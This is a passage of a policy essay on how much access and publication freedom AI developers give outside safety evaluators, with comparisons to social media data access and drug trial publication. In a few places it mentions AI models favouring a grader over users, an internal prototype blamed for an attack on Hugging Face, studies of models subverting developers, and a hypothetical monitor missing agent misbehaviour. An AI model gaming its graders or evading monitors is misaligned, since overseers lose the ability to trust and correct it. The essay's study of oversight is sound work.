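In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" OpenAI intended to give. Chen was also disappointed by what OpenAI saw as an attempt to influence its decisions while talks continued, according to Faisal (2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

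Apollo Research had planned a much broader study. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training gives models a reason to subvert their developers, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether subversion happens when the company uses its models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Data from one part of one model's training could answer the first question only for that part, and it could not show what models did in internal use.

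Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access was not enough to assess the claims. Von Arx founded Nightingale, so the memo and the comments to NPR should count as one critic's view.

Chen's reply depends on the word "initial". In July, Apollo had suggested starting with narrow slices, such as the training data between two neighbouring checkpoints, so that evaluators and developers could build trust and develop methods. If OpenAI plans to widen the access soon, it is roughly following Apollo's advice. But Apollo proposed the slices for developing methods, not for verifying a company's safety claims, and a four-month pilot leaves little time to widen access. In the published reply, Chen did not say what further access OpenAI would give, or when. Talks were continuing on 5 December.

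It would be premature to describe the narrowing as backlash, because Apollo had not yet reported anything from the pilot that OpenAI might want to suppress. OpenAI also invited Apollo in even though their earlier work together had produced an awkward result, that as training goes on, models can increasingly favour what a grader wants over what users ask for.

Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers also found the terms of the embedded programme unacceptable. Before OpenAI announced the programme, three safety researchers it had just fired, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to its oversight bodies. They argued in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that safety staff need to work with third parties in "high-trust, high-bandwidth ways". They have a grievance but also relevant experience, since Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation.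 They said their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If that is right, adding names to the approved list may only give Apollo more interviews with guarded staff.

### Access at other developers

For METR's joint exercise, Google and Meta gave deeper access than most evaluators get before a release, but the assessment lasted only a month, from 16 February to 16 March. xAI did not take part. The White House accord, which all three companies signed, does not specify how deep evaluators' access must be.

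Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of their models. Anyone with enough computing power can then study a model's internals and retrain it without asking permission. On the scale that Charnock and colleagues propose, evaluators have AL3 access to the finished model but perhaps only AL1 information, because the weights do not come with the training data, earlier checkpoints or any record of how the company uses the model. But the developer can't take the weights back in retaliation for a bad report.

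### The developers' case, and which limits it supports

Developers have strong reasons to limit what evaluators see. Even Apollo, which wants more access, concedes that inspecting training runs means seeing some of the most sensitive intellectual property in the world. A company can spend years discovering a training method that fits into two sentences, and an evaluator who has understood it can't forget it. Evaluators also work with competing companies, as METR does with Anthropic and OpenAI, and even a careful evaluator might give one company a hint about the other through the questions it asks.

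A leak could also do harm beyond the company. It could speed up a race that Amodei and Altman both consider too fast, and leaked details of safety filters would help attackers bypass them. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to help with a cyberattack. They add that even grey-box access can let outsiders work out parts of a model's design.

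Companies also hold their customers' private conversations, and hosting evaluators takes staff time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that outside assessment can complement internal safety work but not replace it, because internal teams know their systems so well.

How much secrecy security concerns justify depends partly on how easily the information could leak. Apollo points out that training data is valuable to a rival mainly in bulk. The risk is fairly small if evaluators read the data on the developer's machines, which can limit how much anyone copies. The same is true of reasoning traces. Security is therefore a reason to stop evaluators from taking this material away, but a weak reason to withhold it from them.

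Secrets that can be stated briefly, such as a model's architecture, are harder to protect. Companies can reasonably withhold the ones an assessment doesn't need and rely on confidentiality agreements for the rest. The difficult cases arise when evaluators can't make sense of the training transcripts without knowing the method that produced them.

Better tools may help protect developers' confidential data. A developer could run the evaluator's automated checks on its own data and return only the scores, although Apollo thinks that refining the checks would almost certainly require some raw data. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* for protecting both sides, since evaluators need to keep their test questions private. Charnock and colleagues think existing privacy tools probably need to become more efficient before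 companies can use them reliably at scale.

Customer privacy is a good reason to withhold users' conversations, or to remove identifying details before sharing them. It is a much weaker reason to withhold test transcripts or the records of AI agents working inside the company.

Security concerns do little to justify very short testing windows, because a company that doesn't trust an evaluator with four weeks of access should not trust it with three days either. Release schedules and staff time are more likely explanations. Assessing a training run in progress would avoid much of the delay, since evaluators would not have to wait for a final version.

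The limits on Slack and interviews are partly justified. Company messages include legal advice, personal matters and unrelated product plans, so OpenAI has good reason not to open all of them. It could still let evaluators search the channels about the training run they are assessing. An approved list of interviewees can keep evaluators away from people who work on unrelated secrets, but it also helps the company know who is talking to them, which may deter the employees evaluators most need to hear from.

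Anthropic has similar secrets to protect, yet it lets METR see nearly as much as its own risk assessors do and relies heavily on redacting what METR publishes. OpenAI can also redact reports, but it limits much more of what evaluators see. Anthropic's approach exposes more secrets to six people, and a few weeks without a known leak do not prove it is safe. But METR can at least base its conclusions on evidence that is redacted from its published reports, while an evaluator at OpenAI may not know what evidence it is missing.

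## How social media platforms shut out outside researchers

Researchers who study social media have long depended on the companies they study, which hold the records of what people post and see. For years no law required the platforms to share any of this data, and several gave researchers access and later withdrew it or began charging for it. The European Union (EU) has since made some access compulsory, which makes it possible to compare access that depends on a company's permission with access required by law, and to see how much the legal right improves it.

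### Bans, threats and a lawsuit

Advertisers on Facebook can aim political adverts at narrow groups, so outsiders can't easily tell who saw what. To study this, the Ad Observatory at New York University (NYU) asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the adverts Facebook showed them. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' personal accounts, as Wagner and Nix (2021) reported in *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project*. It also disabled the project's apps and pages and cut off the researchers' access to its APIs, which let outside software request data from the platform.

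Facebook said the researchers were scraping (collecting data from web pages automatically) in breach of its terms of service. It also attributed its decision to disable the accounts to a privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A spokesman soon conceded that the settlement was no reason to disable them, according to a Reuters story in the Lincoln Daily News. He said instead that it required Facebook to have privacy rules, which the researchers had broken. Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the original claim about the settlement was inaccurate, and that shielding targeted advertising from scrutiny conflicted with the FTC's work on privacy.

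Facebook's privacy concern had some basis. A volunteer can agree to share their own feed, but other people's names and comments may appear in it. Facebook was also still dealing with the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic's app had harvested data about users' friends. But disabling personal accounts and API access went well beyond blocking an extension, and the regulator rejected Facebook's use of their settlement as an excuse. The bans look like backlash, even if some of Facebook's privacy staff sincerely thought the extension unsafe.

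AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit based in Berlin, ran a similar project on Instagram, which Facebook owned. From March 2020, its volunteers used a browser add-on to record their feeds. AlgorithmWatch concluded that Instagram favoured right-wing content and pictures of people showing skin. Facebook told the group that the add-on broke its terms and, by the group's account, warned of a "more formal engagement" if the project continued. AlgorithmWatch ended the project in July 2021 because it feared a lawsuit. Facebook told the Daily Caller News Foundation that it had never threatened to sue and had repeatedly looked for ways to continue the project without violating users' privacy. Both accounts could be true, since a small nonprofit might reasonably take an ambiguous phrase from a very large company as a threat.

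In 2023, X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit that had published reports concluding that X's practices encouraged hate speech and misinformation. X accused CCDH of breaking the platform's terms by scraping posts and of violating a federal anti-hacking law. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, as the Knight First Amendment Institute reported in *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*.

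X wanted compensation for the advertisers it had lost. The judge reasoned that those losses came from what the CCDH had published, not from how it had collected the posts. X had not sued for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false. The judge concluded that X was trying to punish the CCDH for its speech. X appealed. Nayar describes a brief in which the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and others asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal.

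This is the clearest backlash of the three cases, because X sought damages for the reports' effect without having to prove the reports wrong. The CCDH won in the trial court after about eight months of litigation, but a smaller group might have given in sooner.

### Closing the tools to everyone

A company can also shut out researchers without targeting anyone in particular. Twitter ended free API access for academics in 2023. The following year Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed CrowdTangle, which researchers and journalists had widely used to track how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) argues that such closures have left a growing gap between the demand for independent evidence and the data available to produce it. "Pro" access to X, formerly Twitter, costs at least $5,000 a month, which is more than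 many research projects can pay.

These decisions are harder to call backlash, because X also charged commercial users and Meta offered researchers a replacement, the Meta Content Library. AlgorithmWatch's *Facebook’s gutting of CrowdTangle*, which is about earlier cuts to the tool, describes those cuts as part of a pattern of Facebook stopping projects that had begun to reveal unwelcome things. That reading is plausible, though AlgorithmWatch has a grievance of its own. But researchers who lose their data halfway through a study are no better off if the company's motive was only financial.

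### Working with Meta on the 2020 election

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta agreed to let outside researchers study how Facebook and Instagram affected voters. Professors Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the academic side of the collaboration and chose 15 colleagues to join them.

Facebook (2020) published good terms beforehand. The academics and the company would record their hypotheses and study plans in advance, so that nobody could quietly drop an unwelcome result. Participants would give explicit consent, the papers would be free to read, and other researchers would get data with identifying details removed. The academics took no money from Meta, and Meta said it had no power to restrict their findings. Meta also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, to observe the work and comment on it publicly.

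In the main experiments, the team changed what consenting users saw for about three months around the election. Some got a chronological feed instead of one ranked by Meta's algorithm, and others got a feed without reshared posts. The first papers came out in July 2023. The changes did not reduce political polarisation, and removing reshared posts left people knowing less about politics. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions* (2023) quotes Michael Wagner's summary of the results.

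Overall, he judged the studies rigorous, transparent and ethical, but did not think the project should be a model for later ones. He wrote that the research was independent, but that this was "independence by permission from Meta", a phrase he discusses in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta was closely involved in choosing the questions and methods, and he found that it had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers", according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

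For example, Meta's researchers expected the experiments on feeds to show no large effects, and they pushed to finish those papers first. In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Michael Wagner says this could be read as an attempt to have the first headlines report no effects that would justify regulation. He does not claim to know the motive, and finishing the simpler papers first would also be normal. Meta influenced which findings existed and when people heard about them, and a promise not to interfere with results would not prevent that, though nobody has shown that Meta suppressed a finding.

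One of the 2023 papers had reported that people with a chronological feed saw more material from untrustworthy sources than people with the usual algorithm, which suggested that the algorithm protected users from misinformation. In a 2024 letter to the journal *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to the algorithm around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. They estimated that these changes had cut misinformation in users' feeds by roughly a quarter. The comparison group had therefore spent part of the study using a version of the algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual.

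Suppose misinformation normally makes up 10 of every 1,000 posts in the ranked feed and 9 of every 1,000 in the chronological feed. If emergency measures cut the ranked feed's figure to 7.5 and leave the chronological feed's unchanged, an experiment during that period will find that the algorithm reduces misinformation, even though it normally increases it.

Meta replied that it had discussed the measures publicly in 2020. That is a fair reply to any charge of concealment, but it doesn't settle what the study can show about Facebook in a normal month, and a reader of the original paper could easily have missed the issue. The criticism applies most directly to the finding about misinformation, and much less to the finding that changing people's feeds for three months had little effect on their political attitudes.

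Munger is more pessimistic in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* He considers the project the best work of its kind, but argues that platforms change too quickly for anyone to repeat such studies or know how far the results apply elsewhere. He wants regulators to compel platforms to measure and disclose their own effects. Someone would still need to check the platforms' measurements.

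### How Article 40 works

The EU's Digital Services Act replaces permission with a legal duty. Its Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month, about a tenth of the population. Researchers must want the data in order to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections and fundamental rights. There are separate routes for public and non-public data:

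| | Public data: Article 40(12) | Non-public data: Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since 2023 | Since October 2025 |
| Examples | Public posts and their view counts | Internal moderation guidelines, records of reported posts |
| Who may apply | Researchers free of commercial interests who can protect the data, with or without a university post | "Vetted" researchers, who must also belong to a research institution |
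| Who decides | The platform | A national regulator |

For public data, researchers apply directly to the platform, which must provide access without undue delay. The route to non-public data is longer:

1. The researchers apply to the regulator in their own country or in the country where the platform has its EU base. The second regulator decides in either case. For most of the large platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.
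2. The regulator checks the researchers' affiliation, independence and data security, and whether they need the data they ask for. It has about 80 working days.
3. If it approves, it sends the platform a formal request on the researchers' behalf.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It may do so only because it does not have the data, or because sharing them would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides whether to accept it.
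5. If the platform still does not comply, the European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The fourth step is a large improvement on researchers needing a platform's permission. The platform can still claim trade secrecy, but it has to give its reasons to a regulator, which can reject them.

### Enforcement so far

On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. It attributed €40 million of this to X's treatment of researchers who wanted public data. The rest was for X's blue checkmarks and its archive of adverts.

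*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the evidence in the Commission's decision. (Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, whose own attempts to get data from X had failed.) For five months after the data-access duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024, it accepted 4.7% of applications. It named only three employees who worked on applications, all part-time. X gave applicants two weeks to answer its questions but repeatedly took more than a month to answer theirs. It sometimes asked for more detail on one point and then rejected the application on another.

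X also rejected applicants for being outside the EU, although the law does not require researchers to be based there. It read "systemic risks" so narrowly that someone collecting posts about elections worldwide to study interference in European ones would not qualify. The Commission disagreed on both points, and held that X could not use its terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from scraping public posts. This protection is similar to the safe harbour that many AI researchers want.

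X cited confidentiality to defend withholding data from a university, but it was selling equivalent data to anyone willing to pay $5,000 a month, which makes that defence hard to accept.

In July 2026, the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act. X promised free access, faster decisions and new terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. The board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several requirements.

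X and its owner, Elon Musk, are asking an EU court to annul the decision, and the US government applied in September to support them (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Challenging a fine in court is legitimate. Some of X's political allies, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee, were less careful when they published the decision and labelled it a "secret censorship decision", since the part on researchers concerned access to posts that anyone could already see.

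Researchers have also gone to court themselves. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin nonprofit, first sued X for data in 2025. It lost its temporary injunction because the court was not persuaded that the matter was urgent, although the judges agreed that it could invoke the Act, according to heise online's *Data access for researchers*. The group tried again before Hungary's election of 12 April 2026. On 17 February, less than eight weeks before the vote, a Berlin appeals court ordered X to provide public data without quotas until the end of June, according to Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*.

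The cases against Meta and TikTok have moved more slowly. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that both had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). It later accepted TikTok's commitments on advertising but left researchers' access unresolved. On 30 November 2026, it made commitments from Meta binding, but these covered how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation. Its wider investigation of Meta continues, including over the lack of an effective tool for outsiders to monitor elections in real time. A Commission spokesperson told The Brussels Times that platforms had not offered strong enough commitments in the other areas (*Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures*, 2026).

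### What researchers have received

The route to non-public data has so far produced very little. Before it opened, 103 of 116 researchers who answered an Irish survey planned to apply within a year, and they expected to make 602 requests between them, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next*. By 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after it opened, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

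*If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes how one of the first applications failed. Goanta and Iamnitchi's team wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, which the Commission was also investigating. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026. It failed five of seven criteria, including proof that the applicants worked at universities, because their documents for that criterion were not in an official language of the Irish authority.

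Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for part of this, since they applied before the regulators had published much guidance, and they accept that such sensitive data needs strict safeguards. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. TikTok did not have to refuse them anything, because a demanding legal procedure can also keep researchers out. A rejected applicant does at least get reasons and can improve the application.

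More researchers have obtained public data, but the data have serious gaps. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) tested the official research tools of Meta and TikTok. They set up artificial accounts during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, recorded every post the platforms showed those accounts, and searched for the same posts through the tools.

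On Instagram, the tool left out 49% of the posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. On TikTok, between 18% and 23% of posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts. TikTok's tool also supplied only 32 of the 186 pieces of information the platform sends to a user's browser with posts. The missing information included labels showing whether the platform had moderated a post or reduced its reach.

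These gaps do more damage than random ones would. Researchers studying elections need to see false posts that reached millions before TikTok removed them, and those posts are among the most likely to be missing. Privacy may justify leaving out some small accounts, but it is a poor reason to hide the platform's own moderation labels. Bekavac and Palmieri could measure the gaps only because they had collected the posts independently. They also worry that X's coming audit will check only whether an application process exists, not what the data contain. X has already replaced one auditor, after receiving the only critical report in the first round of audits under the Act.

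### How far the comparison with AI goes

Frontier AI developers have so far treated outside evaluators better than Facebook and X treated many researchers. No developer in the cases described earlier has sued an evaluator over a report. But Facebook's 2020 election project closely resembles the voluntary agreements of 2026. The project had strong formal protections, including public study plans and a resident observer, yet Facebook still influenced the agenda because it owned the data and the project.

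The comparison with AI developers is weakest on privacy. Platform researchers want records of what millions of identifiable people read and wrote, so a company can nearly always raise a serious privacy objection. AI evaluators mostly want models, test transcripts and training records, which raise fewer privacy problems unless they include customers' conversations. But AI developers have stronger commercial and security reasons for secrecy. X was already selling the data it withheld, while no frontier developer sells its training records. Leaked models or training records might also help someone build a rival model or a weapon, which leaked posts would not.

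AI evaluators also have a harder time than social media researchers checking a company's data. Bekavac and Palmieri could compare the official data with what users saw. An AI evaluator can do something similar with a released model by testing it from an ordinary account, but can't independently observe a training run or agents working inside the company. If the developer supplies incomplete records, the evaluator has to notice from the records themselves, as METR did at OpenAI. A legal right to internal records would therefore need to include a way to check that they are complete.

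The two fields have begun to overlap in law. In August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026), which brings it under Article 40. Researchers may eventually be able to demand non-public data about how ChatGPT affects elections or children. But the designation covers a service people in the EU use, so it probably would not reach an unreleased prototype like the one OpenAI held mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

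## Control over what evaluators may publish

An evaluator with excellent access can still leave readers badly informed if the developer controls what goes into the report. Developers have five main powers over publication. A veto lets a company block the whole report, and a redaction right lets it remove parts. The company may also be able to delay publication or put some subjects off limits. The least familiar power is an attestation requirement, under which evaluators may publish what they learned from the company's staff only if the company formally confirms it.

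A company can use any of these powers to mislead readers without anyone writing a false sentence. Suppose an evaluator examines the software that monitors a developer's AI agents for misbehaviour. The monitor catches 95% of misbehaviour by the released model but only 60% by a newer internal model. An engineer also mentions that the monitor was off for a week in March.

| Power | What the public sees | What a reader may wrongly conclude |
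|---|---|---|
| Veto | Only the company's statement that outsiders examined the monitor | The outsiders were satisfied |
| Redaction | The monitor "missed some misbehaviour" by an internal model, with no figure | It missed very little |
| Delay | The full report, five months late | In the meantime, that nobody had found a fault |
| Limit on subject | The 95% figure alone | The monitor works about as well on every model |
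| Attestation | Both figures, but nothing about March | The monitor ran all year |

Evaluators can repair some of this damage if they are allowed to tell readers that a restriction affected their conclusions. A reader who knows that the company removed an important figure will not assume that the figure was small. When there is no such warning, readers have reason to think that nothing important was removed. In its joint report on four developers, METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. Such statements do not help when a company vetoes publication, because there is no report to include them in.

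### From approval to redaction

METR has said that it tested GPT-4 and Claude in 2023 entirely under non-disclosure agreements, and that it had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.

By 2025, evaluators could publish their results, but OpenAI's contracts required them to get written approval first. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from these contracts. They treated the outputs of unreleased models and the contracts' own terms as confidential, so an evaluator could not freely tell readers what it had agreed to. One less restrictive excerpt exempted academic work based on the publicly available version of a model, and lifted confidentiality after two years from everything except trade secrets. OpenAI also summarised evaluators' results in its system cards (the documents it publishes about a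 new model's abilities and risks) and had the final say over that text.

OpenAI said it reviewed reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Checking accuracy is sensible, but combining the check with a right of approval is risky. A company that sincerely thinks a finding is wrong can then hold up the report until the evaluator gives in, instead of having to argue its case in public. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the clauses, since the public rarely sees such contracts.

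OpenAI reviewed METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5, but METR told readers what kinds of material had been left out. Anthropic meanwhile tried a different approach, in which METR reviewed the company's own risk assessment. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could compare what the public would read with the full argument. METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have been robust to a developer trying to manipulate the review.

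Anthropic revised its report on Claude Opus 4.6 while METR was reviewing it. METR (2026) therefore added another protection by publishing separate reviews of the version it received on 11 February and the version of 3 March. It recommended the first review to readers. If METR had reviewed only the revised version, outsiders could not have told how good Anthropic's reasoning was before METR commented on it.

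METR also wrote that it would have been less confident that the risk was very low if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A company with control over the text might have wanted to soften that statement, because a developer has to make its safety case before release, when it has no such record to rely on.

Anthropic still had a veto over at least one other METR review in 2026, though it did not use it.

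### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic promised not to edit evaluators' key findings, and a few days later OpenAI also endorsed "editorial independence" for them. But on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication. Its two unnamed sources, who were familiar with the talks, said the companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, according to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

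The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second would have been awkward for METR, which now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The argument against letting developers control publication is that the facts they want to keep secret are often also evidence about safety. For example, the amount of computing power used in a training run would interest a competitor, but it also helps an evaluator judge how quickly a model's abilities might grow. A third person, who knew of past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

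Both companies disputed part of the account, in replies that Stan summarises. Anthropic said that its established evaluators choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that a firm new to its models must submit reports for approval until it knows the models better. OpenAI denied wanting a say over entire reports. It said that it normally removes confidential details, and that evaluators may disclose that the cuts were large.

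Anthropic's separate treatment of new firms is understandable, since they are more likely to reveal a secret by accident. But a right to approve a report is in practice a veto, and it applies to the evaluators with the least reputation and bargaining power. A fixed end date would make this right easier to defend.

The fear of leaks has some basis. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. The incidents are a good reason to keep confidential material on the developer's own machines, but a much weaker reason to control reports, because controlling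 what evaluators publish does not prevent theft.

### What the agreements allow

The terms that the companies announced over the following month were looser than the ones Reuters' sources had described:

| Evaluator | What the company may remove | What the evaluator may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Information in narrow, predefined categories | What kind of material is missing, and whether removing it was justified |
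| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

METR's terms seem the best as written. The journalist Dmytro Sizov (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it cannot veto publication, and that the material it can redact includes customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR's right to call a redaction unjustified is valuable because it makes excessive redaction embarrassing.

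METR reported in November that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the first major assessment, which is much broader than a few narrow categories. The assessment may have been done partly under older terms, or the categories may be wider than the examples suggest. The redactions covered most of the best evidence.

METR could describe the gaps, but it found some of them hard to describe clearly without revealing what had been withheld. It also said that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to put it together. Redaction does more harm in such a case, because readers have less reason to take METR's word for it than if the evidence clearly pointed one way. METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range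 of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders who might have argued for one end of that range have little evidence to work with.

The same assessment also shows what an evaluator can achieve when it isn't subject to a veto. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

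Anthropic's public sentence was therefore a fair statement of its best guess. But many readers would take "not yet" to mean well below two, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public learned about the difference because METR had read the private version and could publish the comparison.

Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. The other two evaluators have not reported such a restriction. Transluce says that everything it makes public will relate to assessments of released models. OpenAI has a legitimate reason for the restriction, since results could reveal an unannounced product or give a misleading picture of a prototype that it later fixes. But the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype. If Transluce found that OpenAI's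 tests would have missed that kind of behaviour in a similar model, it could not publish the result.

It is unclear how much the right to disclose restrictions helps here. Transluce describes that right in connection with redactions. If it wrote that the bar on internal models had changed its conclusions, most readers would guess that it had found something bad, and OpenAI might object that this amounted to publishing the result. The full findings will still go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce calls independent. The committee can press OpenAI to act, but it does not replace outside readers.

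Apollo is under an unusual restriction, according to terms that Mowshowitz quotes. It cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

This has some merit, because employees misremember things and repeat rumours, and a formal statement from the company is better evidence than a casual remark. OpenAI would also have much more to lose from a false attestation than from a vague answer. But Apollo's ability to "independently establish" a claim depends on access to records, which OpenAI controls. Asking for an attestation may also expose the source. If only three engineers knew that a monitor was off, OpenAI could infer from a request to confirm it that one of them had talked. Apollo's right to report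 refusals is therefore essential, although a report that lists several refusals with no details may make readers suspicious without telling them much.

OpenAI said when it announced the programme that it can also ask its embedded assessors to delay publication. Some delays are justified, such as one that gives a company time to fix a security hole. In such cases, security researchers often give the company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, and then publish whether or not it has finished. Without a deadline, a company could block publication by delaying it indefinitely.

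### How drug companies used the same powers

Medical researchers have dealt for decades with sponsors who control the publication of research on their own products. In 1987, the maker of Synthroid, the leading American brand of thyroid hormone, commissioned Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with three cheaper versions. The contract forbade publication without the company's written consent. Dong found the four products equivalent by the regulator's usual standard.

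In *Thyroid Storm* (1997), Drummond Rennie, an editor at the medical journal *JAMA*, described how Boots, which had taken over the product, spent years attacking the study. The university investigated the company's complaints and found only minor problems. *JAMA* accepted the paper after peer review and scheduled it for January 1995. But Boots threatened legal action, the university would not defend its researchers in court, and Dong withdrew the paper shortly before publication. Boots's own scientists then published an analysis of Dong's data that reached the opposite conclusion.

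*JAMA* published the paper in April 1997, after the *Wall Street Journal* had exposed the affair and the product's new owner had dropped its objections. Dong and colleagues estimated that switching to the cheaper versions could save $356 million a year. On that estimate, the 27-month delay cost patients and insurers up to $800 million, though not everyone would have switched.

Boots had a scientific argument. Small differences in dose matter with thyroid hormone, and some specialists continued to doubt that the standard test was sensitive enough. But Boots could have made that argument in reply to a published paper. Using the contract to prevent publication was backlash, even if the company's scientists fully believed their criticism.

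James Kahn, at the same university, had a better contract. Kahn and Stephen Lagakos of Harvard led a trial of Remune, an HIV treatment made by the Immune Response Corporation, in about 2,500 patients. The trial stopped early in 1999 because the treatment showed no benefit. The company wanted the paper to include a more favourable-looking analysis of a smaller group of patients, and it withheld some of the final data. The researchers published in *JAMA* in 2000 with the data they had, and the company sought at least $7 million from them and the university in arbitration.

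The company had itself made the data incomplete, though it could fairly say that an analysis of incomplete data might mislead. This time the university backed its researcher, and the finding reached doctors about a year and a half after the trial stopped. The contrast with Dong's case suggests that researchers need both the right to publish and an institution willing to defend it.

These are two dramatic cases, and they cannot show how common the problem was. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) measured it in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*. Turner had worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which receives the results of the trials that companies run to get a drug approved, whether or not anyone publishes them. The team took 74 such trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for each one in the medical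 journals:

| FDA's judgement of the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) reported positive results, but the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials, published and unpublished, to be positive. The published trials also exaggerated the drugs' average benefit over placebo by about a third, with a difference of 0.41 standard deviations in the journals compared with 0.31 in the FDA's files.

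All 12 drugs still beat the placebo when the team counted every trial, but the missing results had made modest drugs look considerably better. Turner and colleagues could not tell how often companies had withheld results and how often journals had rejected them. For AI, the most worrying part of the table may be the 11 trials that appeared in print as positive, because a reader who checked only whether each trial had been published would not have noticed anything wrong.

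### The reforms and their results

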